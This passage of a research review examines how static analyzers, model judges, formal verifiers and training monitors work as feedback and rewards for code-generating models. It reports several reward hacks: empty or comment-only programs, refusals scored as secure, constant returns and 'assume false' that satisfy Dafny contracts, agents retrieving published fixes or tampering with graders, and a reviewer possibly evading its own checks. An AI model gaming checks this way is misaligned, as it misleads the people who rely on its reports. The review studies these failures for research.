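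Lunghi and colleagues also ran FDSP with Semgrep in place of Bandit. In this experiment, the choice of analyzer mattered most when following its findings conflicted with the task. On RiskyPy, the share of working, secure programs differed by less than 5 percentage points between the two versions for every model. On BaxBench, 2.4% of DeepSeek's servers worked after the Bandit version, compared with 44.0% after the Semgrep version and 65.9% without guidance. The repairs in the Bandit version had changed the address where the servers accept connections.

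### When feedback produced real gains

Feedback worked best when a finding described a real problem and the model could make the necessary change. This is a reason to give a weaker model only findings with a small, local fix, such as switching to a safer XML parser. A stronger model can handle some findings that require restructuring, but a developer still has to remove findings that contradict the task.

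Revisions also need a test gate. Kadam's review includes AutoSafeCoder, a multi-agent system that reduced Bandit findings but lowered correctness on HumanEval from 90.85% to 87.80%. Another loop, which used Pylint and Bandit with a test gate on each revision, raised correctness from 38.16% to 47.81%. This comparison is only suggestive because the two used different models and tasks. A gate also catches only the regressions its tests cover, which may be why the loop in Kadam's own experiment lost correctness on hidden tests despite its gate.

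Measuring the gain requires a scorer that wasn't used in the loop. Kadam reports that in a user study of CORE, a tool that repairs code-quality problems, reviewers rejected 55% of the revisions that had passed CodeQL. For the invoice service, a team could give the agent Semgrep's findings as feedback and, once the agent has finished, try to read one customer's invoices with another customer's login. If the team returns a successful attack to the agent for another revision, the next measurement needs an attack that the agent hasn't received.

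## Training experiments with analyzers and judges as reward

Training on a check's results changes the model itself, unlike using them for feedback or selection, so any learned behavior that raises the score without improving the code carries over to later tasks.

### How a combined reward changes a model

The simplest way to train on both tests and an analyzer is to add their scores. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Training Language Models to Generate Quality Code with Program Analysis Feedback*, use this formula in a method called ReaL:

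reward = α × quality + (1 − α) × function

Quality is 1 if the analyzer reports nothing and 0 otherwise. Function is the share of tests the program passes. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets the balance between quality and function. A program that doesn't run gets −1.

Suppose α is 0.5 and a model makes four attempts at the search function `find_invoices`:

| Attempt | Tests passed | Findings | Reward | Advantage |
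|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the user's text to the database as a separate argument | 100% | None | 1 | +0.98 |
| Pastes the text into the database command | 100% | One | 0.5 | −1.26 |
| Always returns an empty list | 25% | None | 0.625 | −0.70 |
| Pastes the text in through a helper that the analyzer can't follow | 100% | None | 1 | +0.98 |

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common training method, compares the attempts at a task with each other, as training on test results does. It subtracts the group's average reward, here 0.78, from each attempt's reward and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation, here 0.22. The result is called the attempt's advantage. The further it is from zero, the more the attempt changes the model.

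The safe query and the hidden flaw have the same advantage, so training reinforces both equally. The empty list gets a higher reward than the working search with a finding, so training would favor the empty list in a group that contained only those two attempts.

Dividing by the standard deviation can also cancel the effect of giving an analyzer a small weight. Suppose all four attempts pass the tests and the analyzer flags one. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0.5 if α is 0.5, and 1, 1, 1 and 0.9 if α is 0.1. The advantages are the same in both cases, +0.58 for each clean attempt and −1.73 for the flagged one. Once a model passes most tests, a noisy analyzer can therefore steer it even with a small weight.

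ReaL uses an older method, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), which compares each attempt with a learned prediction of the reward instead of a group average.

### Training on tests alone or the analyzer alone

Yao and colleagues trained three sizes of the open model Qwen2.5-Coder. For security, they wrote an analyzer that covers 18 weakness types and traces user input to dangerous operations. They designed it to miss as little as possible, even if that meant more false positives. For maintainability, they used MyPy, which reports missing or inconsistent type annotations (notes that state what kind of value a variable holds) in Python code.

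They tested the models on new tasks from three benchmarks: SecCodePLT+ (164 security-sensitive tasks), SafeSQL (85 tasks with database queries) and APPS+ (519 algorithm problems, checked with MyPy). These are the results for the largest model, with 7 billion parameters. Each cell gives the share of programs that passed all tests, the share without findings, and the share that achieved both:

| Reward | SecCodePLT+ | SafeSQL | APPS+ |
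|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30% / 39% / 11% | 65% / 88% / 59% | 59% / 16% / 11% |
| Tests only | 78% / 35% / 29% | 87% / 6% / 4% | 67% / 15% / 12% |
| Analyzer only | 34% / 84% / 29% | 64% / 100% / 64% | 56% / 94% / 54% |
| Both | 76% / 83% / 62% | 86% / 100% / 86% | 67% / 92% / 62% |

Training on tests alone cut the share of SafeSQL programs without findings from 88% to 6%, and the share fell similarly sharply for the smaller models. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory, a quality left out of the reward suffers when it competes with the rewarded qualities for a resource. Here security fell sharply even though a safe query takes hardly more code than an unsafe one.

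Training with the analyzer as the only reward hurt correctness most in the smallest model. On APPS+, the analyzer flagged nothing in 99.8% of that model's programs, but the share that passed the tests fell from 19.7% to 4.4%. In early experiments on another dataset, a model trained only for quality learned to write programs that were empty or contained only comments.

The combined reward clearly worked better than either part alone, but the same analyzers supplied the reward and graded the results, so the study has no held-out measure of security or maintainability. Only the gain in functional correctness was measured independently, using tests for new tasks. On APPS+, much of the quality gain may come from added type annotations, which don't show that the code became easier to change.

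Yao and colleagues also trained models with security tests, instead of their analyzer, as the reward. On SecCodePLT+, the analyzer flagged nothing in 47% of the programs written by the 7-billion-parameter model trained this way, compared with 83% for ReaL. That comparison favors ReaL, which was trained on the same analyzer. This bias can't explain why ReaL's programs also passed the functional tests more often (76% against 63%). The evaluation lacks a security measure that ReaL wasn't trained on, which running the security tests on its programs would have provided.

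### No code counts as secure code

Liu, Diwan and colleagues (2025) had the same problem in *PurpCode* with CodeGuru, Amazon's analyzer. Their model learned that a response without code is always "secure". They changed the reward for security tasks to 1 for secure code, 0.8 for a refusal without code, and 0 for vulnerable code. Refusals keep a high reward because the model should refuse malicious requests.

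Under this rule, writing code yields a higher average reward than refusing only if the code is secure more than 80% of the time. A model could therefore learn to refuse harmless but difficult requests. To counter this, Liu and colleagues also trained on ordinary programming tasks with tests and on harmless security questions, which seems to have worked. On a set of harmless coding requests, the share the model answered with code that passed CodeGuru rose from 83.9% to 97.3%. The share for SafeCoder, an older training method, was 51.1%.

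The training had two stages. The model first learned security rules from worked examples and then practiced with GRPO. These are the results for a model with 14 billion parameters:

| Benchmark | Grader | Before | After learning rules | After GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSecEval | CodeGuru | 64.9% | 68.2% | 76.6% |
| CodeLMSec | CodeQL | 39.6% | 54.7% | 98.4% |
| CWEval, Python tasks | Tests and CodeQL | 48.0% | 52.0% | 52.0% |
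| HumanEval+ | Tests | 79.9% | 81.1% | 82.4% |

CodeLMSec is scored with CodeQL, while the reward came from CodeGuru, so the jump on CodeLMSec is evidence that the model learned more than how to satisfy CodeGuru. But CodeLMSec doesn't require the code to work, and the two analyzers probably look for many of the same patterns. On CWEval, which counts only code that is both secure and working, the GRPO stage did not improve the score. The scores suggest that the CWEval set had only 25 tasks, so it could easily have missed a moderate gain.

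*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) reports a small pilot in which the verdict of the analyzer, Bandit, carried almost no information. A model with 1.3 billion parameters was trained on a reward that gave 60% weight to a function score and 40% to freedom from Bandit findings. The function score gave partial credit to help a weak model get started: 0.2 for valid Python, 0.4 for running without an error, 0.6 for printing anything, and more for each test passed. A program that prints one arbitrary word and has no findings therefore earns 0.76 out of 1.

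On 20 new tasks, every version of the model was 100% clean under Bandit, including the one from before reinforcement learning, so reinforcement learning couldn't raise the score. In the best version, 40% of the programs weren't valid Python, and Bandit couldn't have found flaws in those because it needs a syntax tree. Only one of that version's 20 programs (5%) passed at least one test, which is too little evidence that function improved.

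### A trained model as the security reward

Analyzers also have practical drawbacks in training. Many need complete code that compiles, each covers a fixed set of weaknesses, and some are slow. Liu and colleagues reduced the delay by sending programs to CodeGuru in large batches, which let them check thousands in under a minute. Wu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model*, instead trained a language model to decide whether code is vulnerable:

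1. They collected real code samples with a known weakness type and a label, vulnerable or not.
2. GPT-4.1 wrote an explanation for labeled samples, covering what the code does, which weaknesses it might have, and whether each is present. A model with 8 billion parameters learned to write such explanations and end with a verdict.
3. They then trained that model with GRPO, giving a reward when its verdict matched the label.

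The resulting reward model also receives as input the type of weakness that each training task tends to provoke, so it doesn't have to search for every type.

Wu and colleagues tested it on four labeled datasets. On average, it flagged 81% of the vulnerable samples, and 59% of the samples it flagged were vulnerable. Its F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 67.9, slightly above GPT-4.1's 66.3. But two of the datasets came from collections that also supplied training examples, and GPT-4.1 did slightly better on the other two.

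The 24,000 programming tasks for the main training had no tests. To discourage broken code, Wu and colleagues compared each new program with the answer that the model gave before training. The reward has four parts:

- 1 point for the correct output format.
- 2 points if the reward model finds no vulnerability.
- A length score of 1 if the program is at most 30% shorter or 50% longer than the original answer, −0.5 if it is 30–50% shorter, and −2 otherwise.
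- For programs judged secure, another 2 × length score × (1 + similarity), where similarity runs from 0 to 1 and compares the structure of the two programs.

A secure program of similar length with a similarity of 0.8 gets a reward of 7.6. An insecure one of similar length gets 2 and an empty one gets −3, so deleting the code scores worse than leaving it insecure. One weakness is that the reward favors keeping the original answer's structure even if that answer was wrong.

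Wu and colleagues measured the results on two benchmarks that the reward model did not grade. The combined score in this table averages how well each program works, counting insecure programs as zero:

| Model | CyberSecEval, before → after | CWEval, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 7B | 21.0% → 25.8% | 19.0% → 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 3B | 26.5% → 29.5% | 30.4% → 34.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 32.0% → 37.3% | 32.9% → 34.3% |

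The held-out measures rose with the reward in five of six cases. The average gain was 4.4 points on CyberSecEval but only 1.5 on CWEval. CWEval is the stronger evidence because it runs tests to check whether the code works, whereas a language model judged this for CyberSecEval. The paper's headline improvement of roughly 10% is relative, and for the larger Qwen model it amounts to 3.4 points across both benchmarks. By contrast, two earlier training methods, SafeCoder and ProSec, each lowered this model's combined score by about 12 points.

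The similarity term may not be worth having. Without it, fewer programs worked but more were secure, and the combined score rose by half a point.

### Rewards that require a working attack

A reward can also depend on whether an attack succeeds when a program runs it. *Peer Pressure* (Pahwa, Ge and colleagues, 2026) used such rewards to train models that review code, rather than models that write code for users.

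An attacking model and a reviewing model train against each other in isolated copies of real applications. The attacking model writes a patch that completes an ordinary development task. In about 70% of cases, the patch must also introduce a known type of weakness at a place where the researchers have already confirmed an attack works. In the other cases, it must introduce no weakness. The reviewing model decides whether the patch is vulnerable.

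A grading program applies the patch, builds the application, runs its tests and launches the prepared attack. The attacking model gets no reward if any of these steps fails or the attack's outcome doesn't match the assignment. Otherwise its reward is 1 minus the reviewers' average confidence in the correct verdict, so an average confidence of 68% gives a reward of 0.32. Reviewers earn more for confident correct verdicts and lose reward for false alarms. Each side has four models because a single pair tends to settle on one strategy and stop learning.

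The reviewer's accuracy rose on held-out code as well. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of vulnerable patches flagged and the share of clean patches accepted, so guessing gives 50%. These are the results on four applications that were not used in training:

| Reviewer | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 55.9% |
| Trained on labeled security examples | 59.3% |
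| Claude Opus 4.8, with notes from earlier reviews but no further training | 60.4% |
| Trained against an attacker that doesn't change | 60.8% |
| Trained against an attacker that also learns | 64.8% |

The last reviewer reached 87.0% on the application used for training, so much of its skill did not transfer to other applications. Training on seven applications instead of one raised the average on unseen applications to 67.6%. The largest gain, from 61.7% to 69.0%, was for broken authorization, the kind of flaw in the invoice endpoint.

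After training, a larger reviewer that searches whole projects found 23 of 172 published vulnerabilities in other software, up from 7, but it still missed 87%. False alarms would also be a problem in practice. Pahwa and colleagues calculate that if 1% of patches were vulnerable, only 7.8% of the smaller reviewer's alarms on the training application would be correct.

They also measured what would have happened if a static check had decided whether a patch was vulnerable. They ran both the static check and the attacks on 600 patches:

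| | Attack succeeded | No attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Static check flagged the patch | 390 | 35 |
| Static check passed the patch | 19 | 156 |

The static check missed 19 of the 409 exploitable patches (4.6%), and these made up 11% of the patches it passed. Pahwa and colleagues are more concerned about the 35 patches it wrongly flagged, because a reward based on the static check would have credited the attacking model for weaknesses that no attack could trigger.

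The 4.6% rate is much lower than the miss rates in the accuracy studies, probably because this check looked for a few known weakness types in small changes. The rate also doesn't reflect optimization pressure, because neither model's reward depended on the static check.

### Monitoring how an agent passes the tests

Judges can also make test-based rewards more reliable. In *The Verification Horizon*, a judging agent explores the project for each training task beforehand and decides whether the request is clear and whether the tests check what the request asks for. On the second question, the version that best balanced precision and recall had 76% precision and 87% recall against human labels.

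Training on the tasks that passed this filter raised scores on SWE-bench Multilingual and SWE-Bench Pro and left them about the same on SWE-bench Verified. These benchmarks were separate from the training tasks, although they also grade by tests. Faulty tasks were especially common among those the model never solved, so an unsolved task may be faulty rather than hard.

An agent can pass even good tests by illegitimate means, such as looking up the published fix. The Qwen Team had removed later changes from the projects' histories and disabled network access where tasks didn't need it, but its review of training attempts still found agents retrieving existing solutions in 4.3% of them. Of those attempts, 72% passed, compared with an average of 60%. Agents tampered with the grading program in 8.3% of attempts, but only 41% of those passed. Reinforcement learning would tend to make retrieval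 more common, since it earns a reward more often.

The Qwen Team therefore added a monitor to the training. It logs each attempt's commands, network requests and edits, compares them with a list of suspicious patterns, and reduces the reward for matches. At intervals, a reviewing agent inspects recent attempts for new shortcuts and adds recurring ones to the list. The table shows averages over three versions of SWE-bench:

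| Outcome | Trained without monitor | Trained with monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the tests without flagged behavior | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passes the tests with flagged behavior | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Passes the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The last row is the sum of the other two. The total pass rate fell by 7.7 points, while the clean pass rate rose by 20.3. A developer who looked only at test results would have chosen the model trained without the monitor.

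The same monitor supplied the penalty and defined which passes were clean, so the clean pass rate isn't a held-out measure. If the agent had learned shortcuts that the monitor doesn't recognize, passes that used them would count as clean, and the table would look similar. Updating the list of patterns makes this less likely. A better test would be to run both models in an environment where no copy of the solution is accessible.

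### Judges that read a web page and judges that use it

For web pages, the Qwen Team used judges with an average of about 26 criteria per task. One judge, which received the source code and screenshots, ranked eight models much as people did, with rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.91. But it agreed with people on only 34–41% of individual comparisons between pages, though ties may explain some of the disagreement. Agreement on individual comparisons matters more for training, because training depends on differences between attempts at one task.

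Models exploited this kind of judge by writing longer code. Output length stayed stable with the interactive judge. For this judge, a model first plans a complete list of actions, such as clicking, scrolling or filling in a form. A program then carries them out in a browser and records the result, and the judge grades the recording together with the source code. Code length could in principle still influence the judge, but the recording shows whether the extra code does anything.

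When the Qwen Team trained a model on the best of four pages, as chosen by the interactive judge, the model's score in an evaluation by people rose from 78 to 84. Human evaluation is a good held-out measure here because it isn't another automated check. But the result covers only training on selected pages, which optimizes against the judge less strongly than the reinforcement learning in which static judges failed.

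People can also supply the training signal. The Qwen Team collected 125,528 conversations between engineers at its company and a coding assistant, and a language model labeled each engineer's reply as positive, neutral or negative. Of the replies after the opening requests, 76.6% were neutral, 20.0% negative and only 3.5% positive, because satisfied users usually just continue with the next request. Training on these labels improved results on five internal benchmarks, by 13.3 points on one of them. Since the benchmarks are private, outsiders can't check how closely they resemble the training conversations.

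## Training experiments with a program verifier as reward

Unlike an analyzer or a judge, a program verifier that works correctly never approves code that violates the rule it checks. So if a model earns full reward for code nobody would want, usually either the specification is flawed or the training program let the model bypass the proof.

### A contract that a constant satisfies

Tan (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to write programs in Dafny. Each task gave the model a plain-language description, a contract (the method's preconditions and postconditions) and an empty method to fill in. A program earned a reward of 1 if it verified and 0.1 if it only compiled. It earned nothing if the model changed the contract or told Dafny to skip a proof.

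On 265 new tasks, the average reward rose from 0.022 to a peak of 0.581. The thesis presents these figures as 2.2% and 58.1%, but programs that only compiled also earned some reward, so the figures aren't the share of programs that verified. That share was between 53% and 58% at the peak.

Tan then read the model's answers to five of the new tasks, recorded throughout training, and found programs that passed the verifier without solving the problem. One task was about packing cowbells, but its contract required only that the result not be negative, so the model returned 0.

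The same thing could happen with a method that finds a company's largest invoice:

```dafny
method LargestTotal(totals: seq<int>) returns (largest: int)
  requires |totals| > 0
  requires forall t :: t in totals ==> t >= 0
  ensures largest >= 0
{
  largest := 0;
}
```

This verifies. Suppose the developer replaces the `ensures` line with a stronger one:

```dafny
  ensures forall t :: t in totals ==> t <= largest
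```

Returning 0 now fails, because some invoices are above zero. But a method that adds up all the totals would still meet the contract, since the sum is at least as large as each of them. One more line rules that out:

```dafny
  ensures largest in totals
```

Only the largest total satisfies both lines.

### A helper that contains the answer

In another task, the model had to compute the remaining area of a farm. The task included a function, `RemainingFarmArea`, that calculated this area, and the contract required the result to equal the function's value. The model called the function instead of writing the calculation itself.

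Tan classifies both shortcuts as specification hacking, but they do different kinds of harm. A method that always returns 0 is wrong, while one that calls `RemainingFarmArea` is correct and a maintainer would probably prefer it to a second copy of the formula. The second shortcut harms training, because the model earns full reward without practicing writing or proving anything difficult.

Five tasks are too few to estimate how common either shortcut was. The recorded programs became shorter and more alike during training, which is consistent with widespread shortcuts, but easy problems also have short solutions.

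### What filtering the tasks changed

Tan next had Claude Opus 4.5 rate 2,334 Dafny tasks on how well the contract matched the description, how much of the solution the contract gave away, and how difficult the task was. Of these, 1,149 passed. Of the 677 tasks from APPS, which supplied the first experiment's problems, 196 passed.

With the filtered tasks, the average reward on new problems started at 0.003, peaked at 0.247 and ended at 0.097. The drop from the earlier reward doesn't measure how much of that reward came from shortcuts, because the filter also removed easy tasks and the required answer format had changed. Harder tasks also gave the model less to learn from. If 0.3% of programs verify, only about one in 42 groups of eight attempts contains a verified program.

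In a third experiment, a model with 30 billion parameters had up to four attempts per task and received Dafny's error messages after each failure. The share of new tasks it solved within four attempts rose from 5.4% to 31.1%. The thesis's summary compares the 31.1% with the 9.7% at the end of the previous experiment, but that experiment used a smaller model and a single attempt, so the difference can't be credited to the error messages. The model rarely used the messages successfully. Of 90 verified solutions in the validation logs, 87 came on the first attempt. After a failed first attempt in training, the model went on to submit empty or nearly empty code in more than half of cases.

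### When the model writes the contract

Tan's model had to work with a fixed contract. *Re:Form* (Yan, Che and colleagues, 2025) reversed the task by giving models finished Dafny code and training them to write the contract. This makes the weak-contract problem worse, because a model can pass verification by writing a contract that guarantees less.

When the reward covered only valid syntax and successful verification, the share of contracts that verified rose, while the share at least as strong as a reference contract kept falling. The models left out clauses they couldn't get verified and wrote trivial ones.

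Yan and colleagues therefore added a reward for matching or exceeding the reference contract. Dafny decides this by trying to prove two statements:

1. Every input that the reference contract permits is also permitted by the new one.
2. For those inputs, the new postcondition implies the reference postcondition.

Suppose the reference for `LargestTotal` contains the two strong postconditions. A contract whose only postcondition is `largest >= 0` fails the second test. A contract that also requires a sorted list fails the first, because it excludes inputs that the reference permits. The two tests would accept an impossible postcondition such as `ensures false`, because a false statement implies everything. The code must therefore also verify against the new contract.

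The extra reward slightly lowered the share of contracts that verified but stopped the decline in their strength. It also led to some contracts that were better than the references. For one signal-processing function, the trained model wrote a postcondition stating exactly how each output value follows from the input. This postcondition appeared neither in the training data nor in 128 attempts by the model before reinforcement learning. With 128 attempts per program, the trained model wrote a new and meaningful postcondition for about 8% of programs. Training on a verifier can therefore teach models to write better contracts as well as to cheat, at least when the reward discourages weak contracts.

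The strength comparison also supplied the reward, though, so it is not a held-out measure. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the reference contracts and people only spot-checked them, so some may be weak. A contract written from existing code can also repeat that code's mistakes.

### An audit that overrules the verifier

In *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) went back to fixed contracts and trained agents that could run the verifier repeatedly before submitting. In one task, the agent writes both the code and its proof, meaning the loop invariants and other statements that the verifier needs. In the other, it gets correct code and writes only the proof.

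An audit checks each submission in two ways. It compares the submitted contract with the original, and it looks for commands that make the verifier accept something without proof. The score of a submission is

score = share proved − 1 (if the audit fails) − 3 (if the agent skipped a proof) + 2 (if everything verifies and no proof was skipped).

The share proved is a weighted fraction of the statements that the original task requires the verifier to prove. If the only statements counted for `LargestTotal` are its two postconditions, and a program meets one of them, the share is 0.5. The training program fixes the list of statements beforehand, so an agent can't raise its share by adding easy ones.

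A complete, honest proof therefore scores between 2 and 3, and an honest partial proof between 0 and 1. A program that verifies against an altered contract should score between −1 and 0. The printed formula would still add the bonus of 2 to that program's score, but according to the paper the audit withholds it, and the logged scores are consistent with this. In one logged episode, the agent submitted an essentially empty program. Dafny reported success because there was nothing left to prove, but the audit found that the contract was missing, and the submission scored −0.6.

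In another episode, the contract was impossible to satisfy. For any two natural numbers more than 2 apart, the method had to return a natural number whose square lies strictly between them, but no such number exists for 4 and 8. The agent worked this out and wrote `assume false`, which makes Dafny accept anything that follows. Dafny reported success, but the audit rightly rejected the submission, which scored −3 instead of 3. The most useful response would have been to tell the developer that the contract is impossible, but an agent that did only that, without submitting a program, would have scored −1.5.

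On DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the audit at the start of training, depending on model size. Training can't have caused these initial failures, and for the largest model the rate fell to nearly zero. Many of the failures were probably not attempts to cheat. In some logged submissions, the agent replaced a `for` loop with a `while` loop or mixed its own commentary into the program.

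Ma and colleagues report no training run without the audit, so we don't know how much it contributed or whether agents would have learned to exploit its absence. The low final rate was also measured by the audit, which searches for skipped proofs using a list of known commands. A submission that skipped a proof with an unlisted command would count as a success.

### Gains on familiar and unfamiliar benchmarks

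The table shows the share of new tasks that the largest model (35 billion parameters) solved before and after training. A solution had to pass both the verifier and the audit. The last three benchmarks were not used in training.

| Benchmark | Language | Code and proof | Proof only |
|---|---|---|---|
| DafnyBench | Dafny | 66.1% → 93.5% | 67.4% → 76.7% |
| SWE-Proof | Python | 56.3% → 100% | 3.1% → 68.8% |
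| HumanEval-Dafny | Dafny | 67.9% → 92.4% | 54.5% → 70.0% |
| HumanEval-Nagini | Python | 40.7% → 54.4% | 23.1% → 36.4% |
| HumanEval-Verus | Rust | 17.2% → 36.6% | 9.5% → 13.1% |

The gains on the unfamiliar benchmarks suggest that the model learned more than patterns specific to one task collection. The evidence is strongest for Dafny and for writing Rust code with its proof. The two Python gains fall just short of the usual significance level, and the gain on Rust proofs could easily be due to chance. Part of the improvement came from the trained model always submitting something, whereas the untrained model submitted nothing in 2–13% of episodes.

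Credit for partial proofs made a large difference when the agent wrote both code and proof. The DafnyBench result was 93.5% with partial credit and 71.0% with a reward of 1 for a sound, verified program and 0 for anything else. When the agent wrote only proofs, the difference was 1.5 points.

The code-and-proof results for DafnyBench and SWE-Proof also depend on a second model, which Ma and colleagues trained only to write proofs. It rewrites the proof in each submission, and the better version counts. Without this model, the results were 88.7% on DafnyBench and 87.5% on SWE-Proof.

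### What a score of 100% leaves out

The perfect score on SWE-Proof may rest on fewer tasks than the paper states. The paper reports 109 held-out tasks, but 56.3% and 87.5% are not possible results for 109 tasks, and they match 18 and 28 out of 32. With no failures in 32 tasks, the true failure rate could be as high as about 9%, compared with 3% for 109 tasks. Ma and colleagues also chose the best version of the model by its score on the held-out tasks, which makes the result somewhat optimistic.

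The proof also covers only a small Python program that stands in for the repair, not the real project. When the agent also had to repair the project, it resolved 59.6% of issues before further training and 72.5% afterwards, as measured by the project's hidden tests. In the last evaluation, 95 of 109 episodes had a verified program but only 79 had a patch that passed, so at least 16 episodes had a verified program and a failed repair. The reward in this experiment included test results from the training tasks, so the improvement can't be attributed to the verifier alone.

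Even within the small program, the contract can leave out behavior that matters. One SWE-Proof task concerns renaming a database table. The program must return an empty list of operations if the name doesn't change and at least one operation if it does, but the contract deliberately doesn't specify which operations or how many. A program that always returned the same single operation for a changed name would meet this contract while ignoring every other table that refers to the renamed one. In the logged episode, the agent did write an operation for each related table, although the contract didn't require this.

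These experiments still had a proxy problem, but it was now in the specification. Tan similarly concludes that a verifier replaces the learned judge but makes the formal contract part of the reward. This is still better than a judge with unknown biases, because people can read a contract before training and correct it when a model exploits a gap. But they have to do this for every task, and a language model's ratings or a model-written reference can only partly replace that work.

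None of the three rewards included maintainability, and none of the studies measured it. Contracts might still help whoever changes the code next, since they state what the code must do and the verifier would reject a change that violates them. Testing this would require an experiment in which agents or people modify verified code, with and without its contract.

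## Field evidence from deployed agents and reviewers

Records from ordinary software projects, where agents and automated checks already work together, cover far more code than any experiment. But developers choose which tools to use and on what code, whereas researchers in an experiment can run the same task with and without a check. The records therefore rarely show what would have happened without the agent or the check.

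### OpenAI's code reviewer

*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2025) describes a model-based reviewer that checks every pull request inside OpenAI. By October 2025, it also handled more than 100,000 external pull requests a day. The reviewer is part of OpenAI's own product, Codex, and outsiders can't check the figures.

The reviewer writes comments about specific problems instead of giving a grade. Trębacz and colleagues tuned it for precision and accepted somewhat lower recall, because developers stop using a tool that raises too many false alarms. They want the reviewer to make comments with a high expected value:

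value = P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking the comment − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment about a bug saves an hour, checking any comment takes 5 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 10 minutes through distraction and lost trust. The comment is worth making if it has more than a 21% chance of being right. If a comment about a typo would save only 4 minutes, it isn't worth making even if it is certain to be right.

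OpenAI uses different checks in training, where no person has to read the false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues accept oversensitivity in those checks, as Yao and colleagues did in their security analyzer, but warn that a model trained too hard on such a signal may learn overly cautious or stylized habits.

Most earlier automated reviewers received only the diff (the list of changed lines) and perhaps a little surrounding code. GPT-5 found many important problems this way but also raised many false alarms. When it could read the whole repository and run code, it found more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training it specifically for review improved it further. In the invoice patch, for example, the diff contains no ownership check, but a reviewer has to read the rest of the repository to know whether a shared function already performs one before `get_invoice` runs.

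### Why an accepted comment isn't a confirmed defect

Authors changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on human pull requests.

An edit shows that the author acted on a comment, but the comment may still have been wrong. Suppose the reviewer warns that `cents_to_text` mishandles negative totals. Even if the service never produces a negative total, the author may accept a fix because Codex can write it in seconds. Another author may ignore a correct warning because a release is due. The 52.7% could therefore be higher or lower than the reviewer's precision. It also does not measure recall, because a missed defect produces no comment. To measure precision and recall, engineers would have to examine a random sample of comments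 and a random sample of pull requests, including ones without comments.

Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged pull requests now need follow-up bug fixes. This is closer to a held-out measure, but they give no numbers, and better coding models could have caused the drop.

They warn that teams may start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. They also watch for gaming, because the same underlying model writes and reviews the code and could learn to evade its own checks. They have no direct measure of this, so they compare how often the reviewer raises useful points on Codex's code and on human code. They conclude that the reviewer is about equally effective on both.

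That comparison could easily miss the problem. If Codex learned to write defects that the reviewer doesn't notice, those defects would produce no comments, and the share of comments that lead to edits could stay the same. A test on known defects is more informative. The reviewer consistently found a larger share of them in human code than in Codex's code, and its performance fell faster on Codex's code as its computation was reduced. The defects in Codex's code may simply have been harder to find, so this doesn't prove gaming.

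### Projects that adopted Cursor

Public repositories let outsiders study how a whole project changes after it adopts an agent. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 GitHub projects that adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, between January 2024 and March 2025. It dated each project's adoption by the first commit of a Cursor configuration file.

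Growing projects collect more code and more warnings whether or not they adopt Cursor, so comparing each project only with its own past would be misleading. He and colleagues therefore used a difference-in-differences design, which compares the change in adopting projects with the change in similar projects over the same months. For example, if warnings rose from 100 to 150 in the adopting projects and from 100 to 115 in the others, the adopters would presumably have reached 115 without Cursor. The estimated effect would then be 150/115, an increase of about 30%.

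The comparison group consisted of 1,380 projects that never visibly adopted Cursor. A statistical model estimated how likely each project was to adopt Cursor in a given month, based on its age and recent activity, such as pull requests and active users. He et al. then matched each adopter with three non-adopters that had similar estimates and the same main programming language. Projects that adopted Cursor later also served as comparisons until they did so.

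| Measure | Average change after adoption | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | +2.6% | No |
| Lines added per month | +28.6% | Yes |
| Static analysis warnings | +30.3% | Yes |
| Share of duplicated lines | +7.0% | No |
| Cognitive complexity | +41.6% | Yes |

The gain in speed was brief, but the increases in warnings and complexity lasted. Commits rose 55.4% in the first month and 14.5% in the second, and after that neither commits nor lines added were detectably higher.

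Both quality measures are totals for the whole codebase, so they rise as a project grows. In a second analysis, which tracked codebase size over time, adopting Cursor had no detectable effect on warnings, but complexity was still about 9% higher than expected. The 9% is therefore a better estimate of how much more complex the code itself became. This is still only indirect evidence about maintainability, because in the controlled maintenance experiments, complexity did not predict whether later changes would succeed.

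The causal claim holds only if adopters and non-adopters would have followed parallel trends without Cursor. Their trends did not differ detectably before adoption, which supports this assumption but can't prove it. If a team adopted Cursor in the same month it decided to rush out a new product, the estimate would include the effects of both. A configuration file also doesn't show how much anyone used the tool, and some comparison projects probably used other AI tools. The increases in warnings and complexity were larger in projects where the people who edited the Cursor files made at least 80% of the commits, as one would expect if Cursor caused them.

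*AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?* (2026) applies the same design to projects that received their first pull request from an autonomous agent. Warnings rose by about 18% and complexity by about 39%. Development sped up substantially only in projects where the agent was the first visible AI tool.

These averages may hide large differences between teams. *A Few Pages of Markdown* (Denisov-Blanch, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data by whether a project had committed instructions or settings for its AI tools. Among projects where an agent was the first AI tool, complexity rose 53% without such files and 27% with them. Careful teams may be more likely to write these files, so the paper presents the difference as a hypothesis to test. The Cursor study also gives reason for caution, because complexity rose 41.6% even though every adopter had committed a configuration file.

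### How long issues in AI-authored commits persist

Changes in a project's totals don't show which code an assistant wrote. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) traced 302,579 individual commits in 6,299 GitHub projects with at least 100 stars. They selected commits whose author names, email addresses or co-author lines identified one of five AI assistants. They ran static analyzers on the code before and after each commit and counted new findings on changed lines.

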